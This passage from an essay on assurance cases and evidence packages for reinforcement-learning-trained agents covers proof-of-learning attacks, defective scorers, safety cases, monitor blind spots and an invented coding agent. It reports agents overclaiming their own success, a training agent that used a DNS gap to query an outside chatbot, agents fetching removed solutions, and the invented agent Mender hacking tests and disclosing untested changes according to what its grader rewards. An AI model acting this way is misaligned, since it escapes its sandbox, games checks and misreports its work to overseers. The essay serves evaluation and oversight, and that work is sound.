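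None of these checks would expose a carefully invented log. The most direct test is to repeat the experiment, but even an honest result can be hard to reproduce. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four AI agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, with the target, tolerance and computing budget fixed in advance. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers with released code, data and model weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code.

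A language model graded the runs from their logs and outputs and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. It confirmed 73 successes in 400 attempts, and its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human graders (an F1 of 0.82). The agents' own verdicts were unreliable. One agent claimed 43 successes, of which the grader confirmed at most 10, while another claimed 19 although the grader confirmed 27.

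A failed reproduction is weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, the agent carried out the method faithfully but missed the target, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't say whether the agent, the seed, the hardware or the paper was responsible. The study had no human attempts for comparison, and it omitted Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost. Its results do suggest including the main script and the run manifest in a package. Of the successful attempts, 79% ran the authors' main script, compared with 54% of the failures. For seven papers, the released configuration or model description gave a different setting from the paper, which an automatic comparison with the run manifest could have revealed.

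He and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they had agents rerun released code. One paper on statistical testing states a setting that its code doesn't use, and switching to the stated setting lowered the test's rejection rate by about 4 percentage points. Their automated campaign was less productive, with only 7 of 60 scheduled runs returning complete reports. In several of the checks that passed on the statistical testing paper, the agent had reused a seed or data order already in the evidence, so those checks confirmed the recorded result without testing new conditions.

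Repeating a large training run may cost too much. *Proof-of-learning*, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires repeating only parts of it. The developers save a checkpoint every *k* updates, along with the settings, the order of the training data and hashes of the data. A verifier starts from checkpoint *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* updates and obtains *W′*ₜ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

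‖*W′*ₜ₊ₖ − *W*ₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ δ,

meaning that the recalculated weights are close enough to the stored ones. The tolerance δ is necessary because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. To save time, the verifier repeats only some segments, usually those with the largest changes.

Both the tolerance and the selection of segments make fraud possible. Somebody with a stolen model could invent a series of checkpoints leading to it, each less than δ from the next, and claim a tiny learning rate. The recalculated weights would hardly move, so they would fall within the tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) described another attack that alters the training data so that real updates lead from one invented checkpoint to the next. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, who include several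 of the method's inventors, reported attacks that need less computation. They concluded that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces *proof-of-training-data*, a protocol meant to establish which data produced a model. The developers commit to a random seed in a way that prevents them from picking a convenient one later, then hand over the data, code and checkpoints. The verifier repeats some segments of the training and also tests the checkpoints against the data record. A model temporarily fits recent training data unusually well, so the record is suspect if a checkpoint shows no such effect for the batches that supposedly came just before it. The paper's checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but small additions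 to the data are harder to detect.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates much of its own training data, so a verifier would need further checks, such as calculating whether the stored trajectories are plausible outputs of the checkpoint that supposedly produced them, and rerunning the recorded grader on them to compare the rewards. Even a perfect proof would cover only the run that the developers submitted, so it couldn't reveal other runs that they left out.

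### A record of what the designers intended

Developers still have to argue that the experiment supports the claim, for example in an assurance case. If the claim is that an agent learned what its designers intended, readers also need to know what the designers intended before they saw the results. Otherwise the designers could describe almost any behaviour as intended, as they could with the maze agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line.

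The *Reward Reports* that Gilbert and colleagues propose can supply this record. Each has six sections. In the most relevant one, on *optimization intent*, designers state the system's goal in words and list the metrics that enter the reward. They also list the metrics they monitor but leave out of the reward, with their reasons, and describe known reward hacking in similar systems. Later sections cover how they built and tested the reward. The last section states when they will review the report, which events trigger an earlier review, and what they have changed and why.

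Verma's search agent shows how this would help. A report written before training could have stated that the goal was correct answers, listed the five terms of the reward, and named exact-match accuracy as a metric to monitor. When accuracy fell and Verma changed the reward, the changelog would have recorded the new formula and the reason for it. Readers could then see that the reward had changed but the goal had not. If Verma had instead changed the goal to "well-grounded searches", the failed run would have looked like a success, but the changelog would have shown that the goal had changed.

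The record is useful only if the stated intent is specific enough that an agent could clearly fail to meet it. "Be a helpful assistant" excludes very little, so designers should also name behaviour that would count as failure even if it earned a high reward. Reward Reports also depend on designers' honesty. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the reports with examples but don't test whether they improve decisions. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) add in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that Reward Reports don't track a system's performance on key metrics over time, and they suggest measuring a standard set regularly. In an evidence package, each changelog entry could link to the claim entries and test results from before and after the change.

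### When the evidence turns out to be unusable

A claim entry needs more possible outcomes than "supported" and "refuted", because developers may discover that a planned test can't settle the claim. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming with five kinds of reward. After the first analysis, an audit found four defects in the code scorer. The scorer never ran the tests for one benchmark and never called the checking function it defined for another. Some analysis scripts counted a program as correct if it passed more than half of its tests. A program could also pass by returning an object that compared as equal to anything.

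Every defect could only inflate the scores. Fetanat fixed the defects but didn't publish the corrected scores, because the stored results predated a version of the scorer that treated some problems differently. Three models had trained on rewards from the broken scorer, so Fetanat excluded them as well. The mathematics results didn't depend on the faulty code and remained in the paper.

These exclusions affected two preregistered tests. The first was meant to check whether different scorers ranked the code models differently, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Only two scorers and four models remained, including the starting model. Their τ was 0.548, above the planned agreement threshold of 0.5, but Fetanat didn't substitute this smaller comparison for the planned one. The second was meant to check whether changes early in training predicted a later gap between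 the reward and a better score across ten runs. The broken scorer had recorded that gap as exactly zero in three of those runs. Fetanat reported both tests as not evaluable rather than negative, because neither question could be answered with the planned data.

Fetanat also withdrew an argument that would have been invalid even with a perfect scorer. Two training runs had changed some of the same problems between solved and unsolved, and the earlier analysis treated their agreement on the direction as evidence of a real effect. But each problem has only two possible outcomes, so two runs that both differ from the starting model on a problem must agree. The agreement figure could therefore be computed correctly from the file and still not support the claim.

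Missing files limited what Fetanat could recover. Scores from the two language-model judges showed gains of 0.2 to 1.4 points on code, but the project hadn't stored the judges' verdicts on each problem, so Fetanat couldn't calculate the uncertainty of those gains. When Fetanat generated new answers from two saved checkpoints, about two thirds of the outputs were malformed, unlike the original ones, and the cause is still unknown. Storing a checkpoint's hash with its outputs would at least let developers rule out a mix-up of files.

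Developers can also recheck older claims when they find a better standard of evidence. After measuring how much results varied between seeds, Verma rechecked earlier findings against that variation. The finding that GSM8K training had plateaued held up because the effect was large. The evidence that full fine-tuning had damaged a model's reasoning became stronger, as the model differed from every comparable checkpoint by more than five standard errors. Verma recommends leaving retracted claims visible, with a label and a reason, because readers need to see which claims failed to judge how rigorously the surviving ones were tested.

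Verma's book also shows how such a record can go wrong. One chapter retracts the claim that 4-bit training matches 16-bit training. A later chapter reports that the two did match at 32 billion parameters with four seeds, scoring 52.5% for 4-bit and 50.0% for 16-bit, a difference well within the noise. It says the mistaken claim was an earlier one, that 16-bit training had a 6.7-point advantage. If each claim had a single entry with a dated history of its status, a reader could tell which chapter was out of date.

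## Combining the evidence into an argument, with a worked example

A reader can trace every number in a package to its file and still not know whether the numbers together support the conclusion. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power explain how the evidence supports the conclusion in an *assurance case*. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) cites an international standard that defines an assurance case as an auditable document supporting a top-level claim with systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. When the top-level claim is about safety, engineers call the document a *safety case*.

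### The parts of an assurance case

| Part | What it is | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The conclusion of the whole case | The agent got better because it learned to repair faults |
| Sub-claim | A narrower statement that the top claim depends on | The agent rarely passes by exploiting weak tests |
| Argument | The reason why the sub-claims or evidence are enough | Exploits this rare can't account for a gain this large |
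| Evidence | A stored result | Labels for 300 randomly chosen trajectories |
| Assumption | Something the developers take as true | The people who label trajectories recognize most exploits |
| Defeater | A specific doubt that would break a claim, argument or piece of evidence | One exploit looks just like an ordinary repair |

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists defeaters among the building blocks of Assurance 2.0, a framework for writing assurance cases. The document therefore records doubts separately, next to the claims they call into question. Developers can answer a defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt.

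### Cases for learned components

The best-known method for building an assurance argument for machine learning is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages, from scoping to deployment. At the end of each stage, developers fill in a standard argument with the evidence from that stage.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for agents that generate their own training data. The developers write a training plan and an internal test plan instead of preparing fixed datasets. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system.

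The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements. It must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Missions | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
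| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed until the verification team started it near the obstacle, where it failed to meet two of the three requirements. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise revising the plans.

The evidence is weaker than the verdicts suggest. The sampling error on the success rate is about ±3 points in the largest test and ±6 in the smallest, so none of the tests shows whether the true rate is above or below 60%. As written, the requirement about unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests report averages, and many missions could exceed 20 steps even with an average of 15.5. An assurance case helps because it puts the claim next to the evidence, so a reviewer can see that they don't match.

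### Safety cases at OpenAI

Developers of large language models have begun to adopt the format. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, adds that the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

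The top claim in such a case, unlike the one in an evidence package, is that a training run will do no serious damage even if the model learns the wrong thing. The developers have to argue this because OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. After release, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour, so evidence about what the model learned becomes more important.

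The same news report describes an incident in which a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access turned out to have some. On September 20, an agent training on a search task found a gap in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until October 1. A breach like this would also damage an evidence package, because the agent could have earned its rewards with the chatbot's answers.

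### Why findings don't simply add up

If a top claim depends on all of its sub-claims, doubts about them accumulate. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of a safety case with seven components. They needed 99.3% confidence in each component to have 95% confidence in the conclusion. With 90% confidence in each, and independent doubts, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. They note that several separate lines of support for one claim could raise confidence in it, but this works only if the lines are in fact separate.

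Evidence favours a claim over a rival explanation only as far as the two predict different results. The *likelihood ratio* measures this:

LR = P(result | claim) / P(result | rival).

As in the CoinRun tests, the result multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. A rising training reward is about equally likely whether an agent learned to repair faults or to exploit weak tests, so its ratio is close to 1 and it hardly changes the odds.

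A held-out test can provide stronger evidence. Suppose an agent that repairs faults properly always passes it. An agent that exploits weak tests passes 10% of the time if the grader is sound, and always passes if the grader has the weakness the agent learned to exploit. The developers put the chance of that weakness at 20%. The exploiting agent then passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.28, or about 3.6, in favor of proper repair.

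Under the rival explanation, the probability that the agent passes both the first test and a second one with the same grader is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208. If the second test has a different grader, with an independent 20% chance of such a weakness, the probability is 0.28² = 0.078.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 3.6 | 78% |
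| Two passes with the same grader | 4.8 | 83% |
| Two passes with independent graders | 12.8 | 93% |

The second test with the same grader adds little. Even a thousand such tests couldn't raise the ratio above 1/0.2, or 5, because they would all pass if the grader had the weakness. To raise it above 5, the developers have to audit the grader or use a different one.

When two checks share errors, their agreement is easy to mistake for confirmation. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) compares several ways of checking 456 recorded runs of a customer-service agent for a simulated telephone company. The benchmark's own outcome check marked 231 runs as failures. A monitor, a program meant to give early warning of failure, flagged 161 of those runs, although only 93 would be expected if the two were independent. But the monitor had learned from the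 outcome check's labels, so the overlap was not independent confirmation. Huang therefore counts sources that share labels as a single source of evidence.

The monitor also failed to detect rule violations that the outcome check missed. The company's rules forbade the agent from restoring a phone line after the line's contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 runs, and the outcome check passed 22 of them. The monitor detected none of the 30 violations, while a program that compared each run with the written rules detected all of them.

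Repeated attempts at the same task are also partly dependent. The 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and the agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. If all the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of violations would be 0.66%. Huang counts only the 114 tasks as independent and gets 2.6%. Together, the checks flagged 407 runs, and Huang warns against treating the other 49 as compliant, because each check detects only certain kinds of failure.

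### Evidence from one deployment to another

Huang defines a deployment as a model with its settings, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, including its users and their tasks. Changing any of these may change the agent's behaviour, so evidence about one deployment counts for another only if somebody argues that it transfers.

This applies even to a change that makes the agent safer. Huang tested a gate, a program that refuses to restore a line when the agent has already seen that the contract ended. When Huang replayed the recorded requests, the gate rejected all 30 forbidden ones. If every request goes through the gate and the record of the contract stays available, the agent can't break this rule as recorded. This guarantee doesn't cover the agent without the gate. The old agent's results on other rules also don't carry over to the gated agent, because nobody has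 recorded what it does after a refusal. It might hand the customer to a human, or it might look for a way around the gate, like the coding agents that fetched solutions from the internet after Zarov and colleagues had removed those solutions from the project history.

Sometimes the transfer argument is simple. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) points out that software's reliability depends on how people use it. Suppose a coding agent repairs 90% of small faults and 40% of large ones. On a test with 80% small faults, it scores 80%. For a customer whose faults are 30% small and 70% large, the expected rate is 55%. The customer can calculate this from the original test results, as long as the agent repairs each kind of fault at the same rate in both settings.

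That condition is harder to defend when the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on a supplier's model, which may change without notice. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise holds that evidence from one robot body or set of tasks can't be presumed valid after a material change. A package should therefore list the differences between the tested and the intended deployment. For each result, it should give a good reason to expect the result to hold despite those differences, or include a new test if there is no such reason.

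### A package for an invented agent

Mender and all the figures about it are invented, though the rates resemble those from real experiments. Mender is a coding agent whose developers trained a language model with GRPO to repair faults in Python projects, giving a reward of 1 when the project's tests passed. Before training, they wrote down the intended goal: repair the reported fault, leave other behaviour unchanged, and tell the user about any changes that Mender didn't test. They also decided in advance to release the last checkpoint of the first run. Their draft top claim was that Mender got better because it learned to do what its users want. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

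| Claim | Rival explanation | Test | Result | Artefact | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training reward rose | Later tasks were easier | Score the same 200 training tasks before and after each of five runs | Pass rate rose from 31% to an average of 64% | Reward logs and manifests, including one crashed run | The reward may not reflect the real task |
| Performance on the real task rose | Memorized tasks, or a worse setup for the starting model | 400 tasks newer than the starting model; same prompt and one attempt each; tests by outside programmers | 30% to 42%, a gain of 12.0 points (7.1 to 16.9) | Both checkpoints, all outputs, test code | Tasks from one project may be alike, so the interval may be too narrow |
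| The reward signal caused the rise | Almost any training would have helped | Five runs with the true reward and five with a random one | Average gains of 11.4 and 3.0 points, a difference of 8.4 (4.9 to 11.9) | Configurations, logs and outputs for all ten runs | The true reward also carries the grader's mistakes |
| Mender solves the task in the intended way | It exploits weak tests | Two people read 300 random rewarded trajectories from late in training | 2 hacks (0.7%); at most about 3%, allowing for missed ones | Trajectories, both sets of labels, 50 planted hacks used to estimate recall | Readers may miss exploits unlike the planted ones |
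| Behaviour tracks the intended goal and not the grader | It does what it believes the grader rewards | Two copies with opposite beliefs about who wants untested changes disclosed | **Failed.** Disclosed in 71% of attempts if the grader wanted it, 38% if users did | Training documents, both copies, 600 outputs | With one copy per belief, the size of the effect is uncertain |

The trajectory audit also supports the performance claim. Mender solved 168 of the 400 held-out tasks. If 3% of those solutions were hacks, about five would be invalid, reducing the 12-point gain by 1.3 points. If 48 of the 168 (29%) had been hacks, and the starting model had none, the whole gain would have disappeared.

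Some of the evidence is less independent than the table suggests. The outside programmers' tests scored both the held-out comparison and the control runs, so a flaw in those tests could damage two claims. The developers could check for such a flaw by having someone else compare a sample of the patches with reference solutions.

Mender clearly failed the belief test. One copy of Mender was trained on documents stating that graders reward summaries that mention untested changes and that users dislike such summaries. The other copy was trained on documents stating the reverse. If Mender had followed its users, the second copy would have disclosed untested changes more often. Instead, the log-odds gap was 1.4 (1.0 to 1.7) in the grader's favour, compared with 0.2 (−0.1 to 0.5) for the starting model.

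It would be misleading to report that four of the five claims passed. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that does something similar by counting the resolved defeaters out of the total, and notes that it doesn't define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. Here the unresolved doubt concerns the very thing the top claim asserts. The developers had planned to write:

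> Reinforcement learning taught Mender to repair faults in the way its users want.

The evidence supports only a narrower statement:

> Mender solved 42% of 400 recent Python tasks on the first attempt, up from 30% before reinforcement learning. Training with the true reward gave larger gains than training with a random reward. Readers found hacks in 2 of 300 rewarded attempts from late in training. Whether Mender disclosed untested changes depended on what it believed its grader rewarded, so users should check for such changes themselves.

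The failure also limits what we can conclude from the audit of trajectories. The readers measured the hacking share on tasks that had a grader. If Mender's behaviour depends on its beliefs about graders, that share may differ in ordinary use, where nobody grades it. The revised statement therefore includes the source of the attempts.

The developers could now change the training and test the new checkpoint. They shouldn't keep repeating the belief test with other features until one passes, and they should keep the failed result in the package even if a later version does better.

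### Objections to developer-written packages

People who have spent months training an agent tend to look for evidence that it works. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the developer typically prepares the safety case, so the author also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. One remedy is to assign someone to attack the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for defeaters and writing counter-cases to reduce confirmation bias, and Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to take part.

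In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outside assessors are a good answer to the objection if they can choose their own tests and trajectories and publish unwelcome results. If they only comment on the developer's selection, they will miss many of the problems the developer missed.

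The work and expense of assembling a package are harder to reduce. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for one learned component of a car's emergency brake, notes that AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. Mender's developers needed ten full training runs for the control experiment alone. Small teams can't match this, but much of the package takes few resources. Lyu rescored stored outputs on a laptop, and Rajan's strongest audit cost about 29 cents per task. A small team can also make fewer claims, for example by reporting a gain but not its cause. Barrett and colleagues add that lower-risk systems can justify less confidence and therefore less work. Large laboratories will still find it easier to support the strongest claims about large models, whatever format the package takes.

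Finally, if developers know which tests a package must contain, they can train the agent to pass them. An agent that has practised on a hundred versions of the belief test may do well on the next one and still follow its grader elsewhere. A fixed list also leaves out the argument for why its items are enough. Adler and Klaes criticize safety standards for this omission, because the standards prescribe measures for software without stating how effective those measures must be. The strictest safety level for hardware allows at most one failure in 10,000 uses, while learned classifiers commonly have error rates between one in 10 and one in 1,000, even after developers have applied many recommended measures.

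It is better to keep the claims fixed and vary the tests. Imrie and colleagues' hidden verification plan does this, and it revealed a weakness that the developers' own 1,000 missions had not. But once the developers see the result and train the vehicle on starting positions near obstacles, the test is no longer held out, and the verification team needs a new one.
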